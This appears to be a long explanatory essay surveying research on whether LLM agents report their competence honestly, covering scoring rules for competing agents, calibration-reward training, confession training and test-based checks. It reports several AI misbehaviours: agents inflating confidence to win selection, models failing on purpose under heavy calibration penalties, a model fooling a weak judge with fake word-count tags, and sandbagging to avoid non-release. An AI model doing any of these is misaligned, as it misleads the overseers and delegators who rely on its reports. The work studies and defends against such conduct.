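If an orchestrator scores every forecast with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, honesty is an agent's best choice only if the agent gains nothing else from its report. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this incentive fails when the orchestrator also uses the reports to select an agent.

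Suppose a rival has reported a 74% chance of success and the migration agent believes its own chance is 70%. The agent can get selected by reporting 75%, which overstates its belief by d = 0.05. The expected penalty is ηd², where η is the weight of the score. If η = 1, the penalty is only 0.0025, so the agent gains by overstating whenever being selected is worth more than that.

Giving the score more weight helps, but at any weight some rivals will be close enough to make lying worthwhile. With η = 100, the penalty for the same overstatement would be 0.25. But if the rival were less than one point ahead, a one-point overstatement would be enough to pass it, and the penalty would be only 0.01. The agent gets the whole benefit of selection as soon as it passes the rival, while the penalty shrinks with the square of the overstatement.

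Zhou and colleagues tested whether language models respond to this incentive. They used six agents, two each on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that had found material for 200 web-search queries. For each query, the system would select the two agents that reported the highest confidence in their material. The researchers asked each agent to report its confidence again under different payoffs, while keeping its material and initial confidence fixed.

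When the payoff rewarded selection alone, stated confidence was 0.218 higher on average than in a neutral repeat of the question. Of the agents whose initial confidence was too low for selection, 95.8% now reported enough to be selected. Adding a Brier score to the payoff cut the increase to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff. The models had no tool for calculating payoffs in this test.

Selection and η were both worth 1 in this experiment, so any overstatement that wins selection benefits the agent, because d² can't exceed 1. The models therefore exaggerated less than a perfect calculator would have. In a second test, a tool showed them the expected payoff of every report they could make. With the same Brier score, the share that crossed the cutoff rose to 75.3%. The models exaggerated more when they understood the payoffs better, so a flawed rule may become less safe as agents become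 more capable.

### Removing the gain from selection

Zhou and colleagues propose a rule they call the audited pivot scoring mechanism. To see how it works, suppose the migration agent and one rival have each written a script, and the orchestrator will use only one. The migration agent believes its script has a 60% chance of being right, and the rival has reported 70%. Being selected is worth 1.

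1. **Cancel the benefit of selection.** The platform deducts 1 from whichever agent it selects.
2. **Charge the agent for what it displaces.** If the migration agent is selected, it pays 0.70, the reported chance of success that the orchestrator gives up by not using the rival's script. An agent that isn't selected pays nothing.
3. **Audit a random sample.** Once the reports are in, the platform checks each script with a fixed probability, usually 30% in the experiments, whether or not it selected that script. A selected agent earns 1 if the audit finds its script correct. The platform divides each audit payment by 0.3 to make up for the scripts it doesn't check, so the average payment is the same as if it checked them all.
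4. **Apply a proper score.** Each audited agent also receives a score based on the Brier score, again divided by 0.3.

After the second and third steps, a selected agent expects to earn its own chance of success minus its rival's. The migration agent would expect to earn 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10, so it no longer gains by displacing its rival. Without the fourth step, though, any report below 70% would give it the same result. The proper score added in that step makes 60% its single best report.

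A simpler rule, compensated scoring, keeps the first and fourth steps and the same audits, but drops the charge for displacing others and the reward for a correct script. Boutilier developed it in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) for experts who care about the decisions their forecasts influence. The table shows what the migration agent would expect to gain by reporting 71% instead of its true 60%.

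| Rule | Expected gain from the overstatement |
|---|---|
| Benefit of selection only | +1.000 |
| Benefit of selection and Brier score | +0.988 |
| Compensated scoring | −0.012 |
| Audited pivot mechanism | −0.112 |

Honesty is the best choice under both remedies, but an agent that tells this lie loses about nine times as much under the pivot mechanism as under the other remedy. The larger loss matters if the agent slightly miscalculates its payoffs.

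Zhou and colleagues compared the rules on the 200 search queries, using models that could see the expected payoff of each report.

| | Brier score without compensation | Compensated scoring | Audited pivot mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between report and initial confidence | 0.325 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Agents that crossed the cutoff | 75.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Queries with the same selection as honest reports | 0% | 92.5% | 85.5% |
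| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.729 | 0.412 | 0.403 |

Compensated scoring, the simpler rule, kept reports closer to the models' initial confidence and produced the honest selection more often. The pivot mechanism had a slightly better Brier score, and slightly fewer agents crossed the cutoff under it. For models that can see their payoffs, compensated scoring looks like the better place to start.

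However, the models had a lot of help in this test, because the tool calculated every payoff from the model's initial confidence and the model only had to find the largest number in a list. Zhou and colleagues didn't test either remedy without the tool, so it is unclear whether a model would become more honest if it only read a description of the rules.

The pivot mechanism did better than compensated scoring when payoff calculations contained errors. In one simulation, a program chose reports using payoffs with random errors of about 0.05. Those reports changed who was selected in 18.6% of cases under compensated scoring and 11.2% under the pivot mechanism. Compensated scoring matched the pivot mechanism only when its score weight was about eight times as high, which would make its payments much larger and more variable.

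### What the platform has to know and check

Both remedies require the platform to know how much an agent gains from being selected. Suppose selection is worth 1.05 to the migration agent, but the platform deducts only 1. Under compensated scoring, reporting 71% now brings an expected gain of 0.038. Under the pivot mechanism, the same report still brings a loss, but the agent would gain by overstating if its rival were only four points ahead. In simulated runs with a 5% error in the assumed benefit, the pivot mechanism produced the same selection as honest reports would 46.5% of the time, and compensated scoring did so about 15% of the time.

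A company may know how large this benefit is if it consists of routing credits that the company itself hands out. In an open market, a developer whose agent gets the job might also gain later customers and a better reputation, which the orchestrator can't easily estimate. Zhou and colleagues exclude such outside benefits and collusion between agents from their guarantee, and they assume that each agent considers only the current round.

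The platform must also be able to check the work of agents it didn't select. This was possible in the experiments because every agent finished its work before reporting its confidence. If the orchestrator asks for forecasts before anyone writes a migration script, the platform will have no work to check from the rejected agents unless the orchestrator has them write scripts too.

Paying only for success is more practical for work that hasn't started. If an attempt costs the agent 5 and a correct script earns 8, the agent should accept only when its chance of success is above 62.5%. The orchestrator then has to check only the script it ordered. Choosing among several agents is harder, because they may know their costs and chances of success better than the buyer does. *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty* (2013) sets out this problem, and *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient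 Task Allocation* (2014) explains that a standard auction fails when the buyer relies on bidders' own reports of their chances. For a single task, *Matching Tasks to Agents* (2026) derives a fairly simple rule that maximises the buyer's profit. But an overconfident agent will still accept too many jobs when it is paid only for success, as Barkan and colleagues found with their contracts.

The choice of what to audit must not depend on what the agent reports. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models' reports of which parts of a question influenced their answers. If the platform checks mainly the parts a model calls important, and a check can only lower the model's score, the model scores higher by calling fewer parts important. A program that maximised its score hid 36.9% of the parts this way. When the platform reserved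 10% of its checks for parts chosen regardless of the report, about 98% of the program's reports were truthful.

An orchestrator that checks only the results an agent has hedged could create a similar problem. If a check can only hurt the agent, the agent has a reason to stop hedging. The orchestrator should therefore also check a random sample of the results the agent didn't hedge.

Infrequent audits make the payments erratic. At an audit rate of 10%, each audited result counts ten times. In more than half of the rounds, the platform audited none of the six agents, and payments varied 15 to 30 times as much as with full auditing. The average incentive stays the same, but the proof assumes that agents care only about averages. The models in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment were risk-averse, so they might not respond as the proof predicts.

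### Do agents respond to payoffs at all?

A language model doesn't keep the money its agent earns. A payoff can influence the model through its prompt or its training, or it can influence the developer, who may then change the agent. Most experiments test only the prompt, and their results are mixed.

Zhang and colleagues gave five Qwen and DeepSeek models a choice of reports. When a table listed each report's expected payoff, the models almost always chose the report with the highest, whether or not it was honest. When they saw only a description of the audit rule, they chose honest reports much less often, even under the rule that rewarded honesty. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents misreported extensively when they gained from it, but that a rule that always made honesty the best choice did not make every model more truthful than a rule that didn't.

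Penalties may also have little effect unless something draws the model's attention to them. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four models write competing product listings. Despite an instruction to be honest, 63% to 80% of the claims they added were false. Losing reputation and sales barely changed this. When the prompt explained how false claims led to lost sales, the models often wrote about correcting themselves, but about half of their added claims were still false. When the system instead responded to a drop in the seller's rating with a short note that asked the model to reconsider its recent changes, without mentioning honesty, the share fell to between 6% and 31%.

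Buyers also have to respond to the evidence, or reliable agents earn nothing for being reliable. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), GPT-5.1 agents bought services from GPT-5.1 experts over several rounds. The experts got away with widespread fraud because the buyers looked mostly at prices. Similarly, the orchestrators in DecisionBench often passed over the best-suited agent even when they were shown its measured pass rate.

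Incentives are therefore more likely to work on developers than on models that are only told about them. A developer that loses money on every false claim can lower its agent's forecasts, rewrite its card or retrain the model, whether or not the model can interpret the payment rule.

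## Can agents be trained to report their competence honestly?

Developers can train a model to forecast its own success honestly by rewarding accurate forecasts more than inflated ones. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, such rewards made small models far better calibrated and usually somewhat better at telling their successes from their failures. Another kind of training encourages a model to admit what it did wrong in finished work. None of these experiments included a delegator, so it is still unclear how much either kind of training would help one.

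### Why models learn to guess

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. For mathematics, coding and factual questions, the usual score is 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else. If an agent has a 10% chance of success, an attempt scores 0.1 on average and saying that it can't do the task scores 0, so it should always make an attempt. In *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, an article from MIT's computer science department, the researcher Mehul Damani says that such a model "naturally learns to guess when it is unsure".

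The rule gives the agent no direct reason to inflate its confidence. A correct migration script earns 1 whether the agent called it 60% or 99% likely to work, and a broken one earns 0 either way. But this also means nothing in the training corrects a confidence estimate that is too high.

### A reward for succeeding and forecasting it

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier penalty to the usual score. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and earns

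outcome − (q − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows what this means for an agent whose true chance of success is 60%.

| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

In general, an agent with a chance of success p expects p from the first term. The expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as in the earlier derivation of the Brier score. Subtracting it gives

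p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

The agent does best by stating its true probability of success (q = p), which gives it an average score of p². Since p² rises with p, the agent also does better by choosing the approach most likely to succeed. An agent that honestly reports a 60% chance of success scores 0.36 on average, compared with 0.64 for an honest report of 80%.

An honest agent's expected reward is never negative, so it never gains by declining a hard task. A subagent trained this way should attempt every task and forecast a low chance of success on those it will probably fail. This suits an orchestrator that makes the decision itself, but not one that has to pay for each attempt.

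### When failing on purpose pays

If the developer used only the Brier penalty, without the point for success, the migration agent with a 60% chance of success would lose at least 0.24 on average, even if its forecast was honest. If it instead wrote a script that was bound to fail and forecast a 0% chance, it would lose nothing, which is the best possible score.

A model rewarded only for calibration can end up answering almost every question wrong. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of questions about short texts. With only a calibration reward, either Brier or logarithmic, the model answered at most 0.03% of the questions correctly at any level of difficulty.

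Adding a point for success doesn't help if the penalty is too heavy. With twice the Brier penalty, an honest agent whose chance of success is p expects a score of p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below 50%. The agent then does better by failing on purpose. With the logarithmic score, a standard proper scoring rule, the same happens below about 65%. Damani and colleagues prove that their method works with other proper scores, but only if the score is bounded. The logarithmic score is not, because there is no limit to how many points an agent can lose for a confident mistake.

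The table shows how often the model answered correctly after each kind of training. Tan and colleagues had removed the relevant text from some of the questions.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
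| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the double penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as the calculation predicts. Sometimes it answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. A delegator might prefer that reply to a wrong answer, but the model also gave up on many questions it could have answered. A subagent that did this would look well calibrated while refusing or failing at difficult jobs.

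A model doesn't always game a reward when it can. The double penalty had almost no effect on accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to zero on the other. Tan and colleagues don't establish why the results differed.

Under RLCR, an agent has no reason to fail on purpose, but it has little reason to improve at hard tasks. An agent that raises its chance of success from 0 to 10% gains 0.01 under RLCR, compared with 0.10 under the ordinary reward. If it goes from 80% to 90%, it gains 0.17 instead of 0.10. Tan and colleagues also tested a reward that is about half as large as RLCR's when success is unlikely. In theory, an agent gains nothing by failing deliberately under this reward either, yet accuracy on the easier problems in one mathematics set fell from 53% to 33%. The weak incentive may be the reason, though the experiment doesn't test this directly.

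Developers can also choose whether an agent errs toward overstating or understating its competence. Tan and colleagues designed several rewards under which honest reporting is the best strategy, but which punish overstatement and understatement unequally. In most of their combinations of three small models and four datasets, training with rewards that punished overstatement more harshly made models less overconfident. Such a reward would suit a subagent whose mistakes are serious and hard to detect.

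### Results on single questions

Damani and colleagues used RLCR to train Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. For each question, they removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer it. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other datasets covering general knowledge, science, common sense and mathematics.

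| | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| **Six other sets** | | | |
| Before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error and reduced accuracy by about one point. The model's Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.235 or so that a constant forecast of 62% would have scored, so the model had learned a little more than its average success rate. On the other datasets, training with the ordinary reward made calibration worse than before training, while RLCR halved the original error. The model could still state high confidence in several answers that contradicted one another.

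The improvement came mainly from the reward, not from asking the model to think about its uncertainty. When the researchers prompted the ordinarily trained model to analyse its doubts, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip this analysis, its error was still only 0.09, and it used less than half as many tokens.

A separate program trained to judge the ordinary model's answers did almost as well on HotpotQA as the RLCR model's own forecasts, with an AUROC of 0.66. On the six other datasets, its AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.68 for the RLCR model's forecasts. This gives some support for asking the agent itself rather than a separate judge, at least on unfamiliar work.

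Later results are less encouraging for new kinds of questions. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) used RLCR to train the same model on mathematics and tested it on six sets of reasoning and factual questions. Calibration error was 0.20, compared with 0.50 after ordinary training, but AUROC was only 0.54, compared with 0.50. The model had mostly learned to lower its forecasts. AUROC rose more for a newer model, Qwen3-8B, from 0.55 to 0.66. Damani and colleagues also saw a smaller gain after training on mathematics, from 0.52 to 0.60.

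Lee and Lee's own method, RL-ARC, requires the model to give a second number, its confidence in its reasoning, and penalises the model when that number is high and the answer is wrong. It reduced Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error on the new questions to 0.16 but left AUROC at 0.54. It also reduced accuracy less than RLCR, which could lower it considerably for some models. On mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 59.5% after ordinary training, 52.1% after RLCR and 56.7% after RL-ARC.

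### Agents that search and run code

A subagent usually has tools, and its confidence may depend on which ones it uses. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared the average confidence that Qwen2.5-3B stated with and without tools, using only questions the model got wrong in every set-up.

Web search made the model more confident in its wrong answers. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence rose from 88% without tools to 95% after training with search. A code interpreter had the opposite effect on competition mathematics, where average confidence fell from 97% to 87%. Xuan and colleagues suggest that a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant, while faulty code often produces an error message. The migration agent might become too sure of a postcode rule it found online, and less sure of a script that had crashed twice.

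The tools are hard to compare because the search questions were factual and the coding questions were mathematical. With the interpreter but no special training, the small model also solved fewer problems than it did without tools, so some of its lower confidence may reflect trouble using the interpreter. An average confidence of 87% is still very high for answers that were all wrong.

Xuan and colleagues then trained three small search agents with several rewards. Plain RLCR produced excellent forecasts, but the agents often became worse at the task. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which is 0 for any answer given with zero confidence, whether correct or wrong. An agent that reports zero confidence therefore earns no more for a correct answer than for a wrong one.

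Their modified reward separates the two cases. A correct answer earns at least 1, plus a bonus that grows with confidence. A wrong answer earns at most 0, minus a penalty that grows with confidence:

correct: 1 + a(1 − (1 − q)²)

wrong: −bq².

If the weights a and b are equal, an honest agent with a chance p of success has an expected reward of p + ap². With both weights set to 1, raising the chance of success from 0 to 10% increases the expected reward by 0.11, compared with 0.01 under RLCR. If the weights differ, however, an agent can get a higher expected reward by misreporting its chance of success. For example, when b is twice a, an agent with a 60% chance of success would do best to report 43%.

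The table shows accuracy, calibration error and AUROC, in that order, on SimpleQA-verified, a set of factual questions that the agents had not trained on.

| Model | Ordinary reward | RLCR | Modified reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.8%, 0.61, 0.70 | 21.2%, 0.03, 0.98 | 36.6%, 0.19, 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7%, 0.44, 0.78 | 24.4%, 0.05, 0.94 | 40.9%, 0.15, 0.84 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.2%, 0.29, 0.87 | 33.1%, 0.04, 0.97 | 41.8%, 0.11, 0.93 |

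RLCR agents had the best calibration and discrimination in every row, but the lowest accuracy. An agent can predict its failures very well if it causes them, so neither measure means much without the success rate. An orchestrator with a strong fallback might still prefer an agent that answers a fifth of its questions correctly and can predict which ones, but it should know that it is giving up accuracy for better predictions. The modified reward kept accuracy at about the ordinary level but improved calibration and discrimination less than RLCR did.

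This collapse is hard to reconcile with the small losses that Damani and colleagues found. The weak incentive on hard tasks may matter more when the agent must search before it can answer, but the models and training methods also differed.

Xuan and colleagues also applied a standard correction to the ordinary agents' confidence after training, as a baseline. It reduced the calibration error slightly and, as is usual for such corrections, left every AUROC unchanged. The modified reward therefore taught the agents something a delegator could not have added with such a simple correction.

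The agents had trained with a fixed copy of Wikipedia, and their better calibration carried over when they searched the live web. Discrimination was less consistent, with AUROC rising from 0.66 to 0.82 for the smallest model but falling from 0.83 to 0.77 for Qwen3-4B. The researchers trained separate agents for mathematics with a code interpreter, so those results don't test transfer between tools. Those agents' calibration error fell from 0.15 to 0.06 on a set of mostly manageable problems, but only from 0.69 to 0.57 on the hardest ones.

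### Agents that forecast the end of a long task

Search agents still give one confidence figure for one short answer. Hathidara trained an agent to state, at every step of a longer task, its chance of eventually succeeding. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The agent attempted each task six times, and the training compared every forecast with how that attempt ended. As in RLCR, the agent earned a reward both for succeeding and for forecasting well. Every version of the calibration reward also encouraged the agent either to spread out its forecasts or to avoid 0 and 100%.

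Before training, the agent's forecasts were nearly useless. In a check on 64 tasks, it gave exactly 50% every time. After training, the calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. The success rate stayed at about 20%.

Most of this improvement came from learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, presumably because failed attempts ran longer. Forecasting 5.7% at every step would have given a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

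The forecasts were more informative early on, when stopping a task would still save most of the work. AUROC for the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, compared with 0.71 for an agent trained only to state its confidence in the right format. Among the tenth of these steps where the agent was most confident, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. This would help an orchestrator that starts many tasks and continues only the most promising. The forecasts would be less useful for deciding whether to restart a particular attempt, because the agent had mainly learned which tasks were hard.

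Hathidara repeated the training in a second text game, TextWorld. The agent's success rate rose from 15% to 26%, and it did become better at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task, but only in the first few steps. This shows that the method works in a second environment. It doesn't show that an agent trained on household chores can forecast its success at other kinds of task.

In a related experiment, the choice of reward mattered little. Hathidara trained agents on recordings of attempts at online shopping tasks, using six calibration rewards. All six produced an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 without a calibration reward. Tan and colleagues found much larger differences between rewards, but their models could change the outcome by answering badly, which an agent learning from recordings of past attempts can't do. Training on recordings first might therefore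 be a safer way to teach forecasting, although an agent's old attempts no longer predict its performance well once its abilities change.

### Confessions

A subagent may also leave known faults in its work out of its completion report. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training to address this. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered, it received another message requesting a second output, the confession. This had to list the instructions the answer should have followed, state whether the answer had followed each one, and mention any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

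Another model scored the confession only for honesty, and that score did not affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a test could therefore keep the reward it got by cheating and earn more by admitting it. If admitting it reduced the original reward, the model would have a reason to hide the cheating.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as cheating or ignoring instructions. On average, the model broke an instruction and didn't confess in 4.4% of cases. Judging by the wording, this is a share of all cases, not of violations. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have left 22% of its violations unconfessed. Most of the unconfessed violations involved ambiguous instructions or mistakes that the model hadn't noticed.

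The judge that scores the confession can make mistakes too, so a model might learn to deceive it. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that honesty will usually be easier than deception. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard coding task and a 50% chance of tricking the judge. Cheating then earns more reward on average. But once the model has cheated, it can point to the exact line of code it used to cheat. If this convinces the judge more than half the time, an honest confession earns more reward on average than another attempt at deception.

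In one experiment, a model had to write sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words, and the judge that scored them was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge by putting "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge became worse at spotting these violations as training went on. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet the share of violations that the model confessed rose to nearly 100%.

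Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had behaved well, its reports were mostly right before the training and changed little. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say plainly that it had failed to meet an objective, rather than that it was unsure. Confessions appeared to get worse in one test, where the model read that its developers would not release it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted that it had given wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay below the limit. An orchestrator reading such a confession would know to discard the answers but would not know that it should distrust the agent.

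### Why admitting is easier than forecasting

A migration agent that skipped the foreign addresses can report this honestly by checking its own transcript. Before it starts, it has no record showing whether its script will handle Swiss postcodes correctly, so willingness to tell the truth isn't enough. Confession training rewards candour about things the model can find out, while RLCR rewards a correct estimate of something uncertain.

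The errors that remained after confession training fit this distinction, because in most of them the model didn't know it had gone wrong. Confession training should therefore help most with the "skipped" part of a completion report and least with a success forecast. The list of uncertainties in a confession is the part most like a hedge, but the judge may score it without knowing how the work turned out.

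A confession also covers only what someone thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues note that it may miss problems that someone reading the model's reasoning would notice. The orchestrator would still have to list everything the job involved for the migration agent.

### From small admissions to larger ones

Training a model to be honest about one kind of thing can make it more honest about another. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations built from 385 school-level questions. In each conversation, the model answered a question and then had to say truthfully whether its answer was correct. Half of the answers were false.

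The researchers tested the model on four much longer tasks in which its instructions included a secret goal. In one, it had to book visitors only on American Airlines, even though other flights were far cheaper, and keep this preference confidential. When asked directly afterwards, the original model always denied having a secret goal. The trained model nearly always admitted it and almost never reported one that didn't exist. Training raised the score on a combined measure of missed and false admissions from 0 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task.

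The model still pursued the secret goals as successfully as before. In a separate test where a developer's instructions conflicted with a user's, it followed the developer's 61% of the time, down from 72%. Since the developer had told it to keep the goal secret, some of its new honesty may come from a weaker tendency to follow the developer's instructions. Li and colleagues think this contributes to the result but isn't the main cause.

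The training worked only under fairly specific conditions. Most of the effect disappeared when the model learned to admit false answers that the researchers had inserted, without learning to produce them itself. The admissions also had to match what the model believed. On very hard questions, the researchers used wrong answers that the model consistently believed were right. Training it to call those answers false mostly removed the wider effect, while training it to defend them restored much of it.

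This may create a conflict for a developer that wants both honest reports and accurate forecasts. A forecast has to match what happened, even when the model believed something else. Training an agent to say "my script failed" whenever the tests show it did could teach the agent to repeat a verdict it doesn't yet understand. Showing the agent the test output first should help, because its belief would then match the correct report.

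### More honest or just more thorough?

It is hard to tell whether confession training made OpenAI's model more honest. Training can correct lying only in situations where the model would otherwise have lied, which would also explain why GPT-4.1 learned so little from inserted mistakes. OpenAI's model confessed fairly well before the training, and the tests encouraged it to misbehave in its answer but not necessarily to lie about this afterwards. OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions in the confessions from before the training either. The improvement may therefore have come from the model reporting more carefully and completely.

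A delegator would welcome more thorough reports, whatever the cause, but thoroughness gives less assurance when an agent has a reason to hide something. To test whether training improves honesty, researchers would need situations in which the model lies in its confession before training, so they could check whether it still lies afterward.

The experiment with the weak judge comes closer, since the model learned to trick the judge by itself. But the experiment had no comparison run that trained the main answer in the same way without training confessions, so it isn't clear that the model would have hidden its tricks when asked without confession training.

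It is also unclear whether a separate output for honest statements helps. In experiments at Anthropic, training on honest self-reports raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52% across five new settings, three of which used models trained to lie. Training the model to use a special block reserved for honesty did no better than training it to be honest in its ordinary replies and then asking it to use the block. The result might differ with OpenAI's larger models and different training. A simple check would be to ask for the same confession as an ordinary follow-up question.

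### Would this work between agents?

These studies did not test delegation. No orchestrator used a forecast to decide which agent should do a job, and no subagent lost work because it reported honestly. The forecasting experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters. The models answered questions or played text games, and a program compared their forecasts with the results. The experiments on admissions used larger models that answered questions from researchers.

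The second gap may matter more. OpenAI's method depends on never penalizing the model for what it admits, but an orchestrator that reads a confession will probably use it, for instance by sending the next job to an agent that confesses less. This may not change the model immediately, but its developer might then train or choose a version that admits less. Confession training keeps the incentives separate only during training. The payment rules for competing agents address a similar problem at run time.

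Researchers could test this directly by giving an orchestrator several hundred database migrations, a stronger agent to escalate to, and three versions of the same subagent. The first version would be trained only for success, the second for success and calibration, and the third for success, calibration and confession. The test should include kinds of database absent from training and some jobs on which the first version tends to hide skipped work. The main result should be the total cost of the jobs, including the cost of mistakes, rather than the calibration error.

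The choice of baseline would make a large difference. Suppose the first version always forecasts 90% but succeeds at only 60% of its migrations. With the earlier costs, an orchestrator that relies on this forecast will leave every job with the subagent, at an average cost of 45. One that uses the true success rate will escalate every job, at a cost of 30. Suppose the second version can pick out the half of its jobs where it succeeds 90% of the time, and succeeds at 30% of the rest. The orchestrator will let it do the first half and escalate the others, at an average cost of 22.5. Training appears to save 22.5 per job, but a record of past results would save 15 of that without training, so the trained subagent should be compared with the baseline of 30.

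The experiment should then add a rival subagent and continue the training with a reward for being chosen. If the forecasts stay accurate and the confessions stay complete, the training has produced honesty that lasts under competition. If they get worse, the developer will have to keep the reward for honest reporting separate from the reward for winning work.

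## How can a claim of competence be checked?

A delegator usually can't see how an outside developer trained an agent, so the most direct way to check the agent's claims is to give it tasks whose answers the delegator already knows. The orchestrator could keep twenty old databases that someone has already converted correctly, ask the migration agent to convert them again, and compare the results.

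### Twenty test tasks

Suppose the agent passes if it gets at least 18 of the 20 tasks right. If it has the same chance p of success on each task, and the results are independent, its chance of passing is

190p¹⁸(1 − p)² + 20p¹⁹(1 − p) + p²⁰.

The terms are the chances of getting exactly 18, 19 and 20 right.

| True success rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 3.5% |
| 80% | 21% |
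| 90% | 68% |
| 95% | 92% |

Nearly all agents with a 70% success rate fail the test, but so do about a third of those with a 90% rate. How reliably a pass identifies a better agent depends on the mix of candidates. If half of the candidates succeed 90% of the time and half succeed 70% of the time, about 95% of those that pass are the better kind. If only one candidate in ten is the better kind, the figure falls to 68%.

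A longer test gives fewer wrong results. If the pass mark is 41 out of 50 tasks, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks passes about 98% of the time, and one that succeeds on 70% passes about 4% of the time. Distinguishing a 90% agent from an 80% agent equally reliably takes well over a hundred tasks.

At the earlier cost of 5 per attempt, a test of 20 tasks costs 100, as much as one undetected error. If half of the candidates are the better kind, the orchestrator will test about 2.8 agents on average to find one that passes, at a cost of about 280. Using that agent saves about 14 per job compared with escalating every job, so the testing pays for itself after about 20 jobs, not counting the work of preparing the test tasks. The test makes sense for an agent that will do hundreds of migrations but not for one that will do five.

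Weaknesses on rare kinds of job are harder to detect. Suppose one job in ten has foreign addresses, and the agent succeeds at 95% of domestic jobs but only 30% of foreign ones. The agent would pass a test with 18 domestic databases and 2 foreign ones 60% of the time. To find the weakness reliably, the orchestrator needs a separate test for foreign addresses, and an agent that handles ten kinds of job needs ten tests. If a kind of job comes up only twice a year, checking those two results takes less work than testing the agent on them.

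A short run of successes can't rule out rare but serious errors. At the usual 95% confidence level, 20 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%, and ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 in a row.

### Did the agent earn the pass?

A correct answer is weak evidence of competence if the agent guessed it or found it in the files. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, examined 84 passes that five agent configurations had earned on a benchmark of professional tasks. They reran the benchmark's grader on the saved output, traced where each answer came from, compared the agent's final claim with the result, and repeated each task five times. Only 19 passes (23%) survived all these checks. On Terminal-Bench, 42% of 180 passes did.

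These figures make the passes look worse than they were, because a task failed the repetition check unless all five of its scores fell in the same band (pass, partial or fail). An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task would have mixed results on 41% of them. Such variation is a good reason not to rely on a single pass, but a delegator that wants to estimate a success rate should expect some failures.

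The passes with no traceable computation are more worrying. Every model had some, though the rates varied tenfold. An orchestrator can reduce the risk by keeping the answers out of the files it sends and grading the converted database instead of the agent's account of it.

### A claim with evidence attached

Testing every agent from scratch is expensive, so Mittal proposes that developers publish claims that others can check. An agent card would give a success rate for each skill, the test behind it, the date of the test, the model version and an expiry date. For the migration agent, it might look like this:

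```json
{
  "skill": "schema-migration",
  "successRate": 0.91,
  "test": "Public migration suite, 200 tasks, domestic addresses",
  "tested": "2026-11-20",
  "modelVersion": "v3.2",
  "knownLimits": "Less accurate on schemas above 8,000 tokens",
  "expires": "2026-12-20"
}
```

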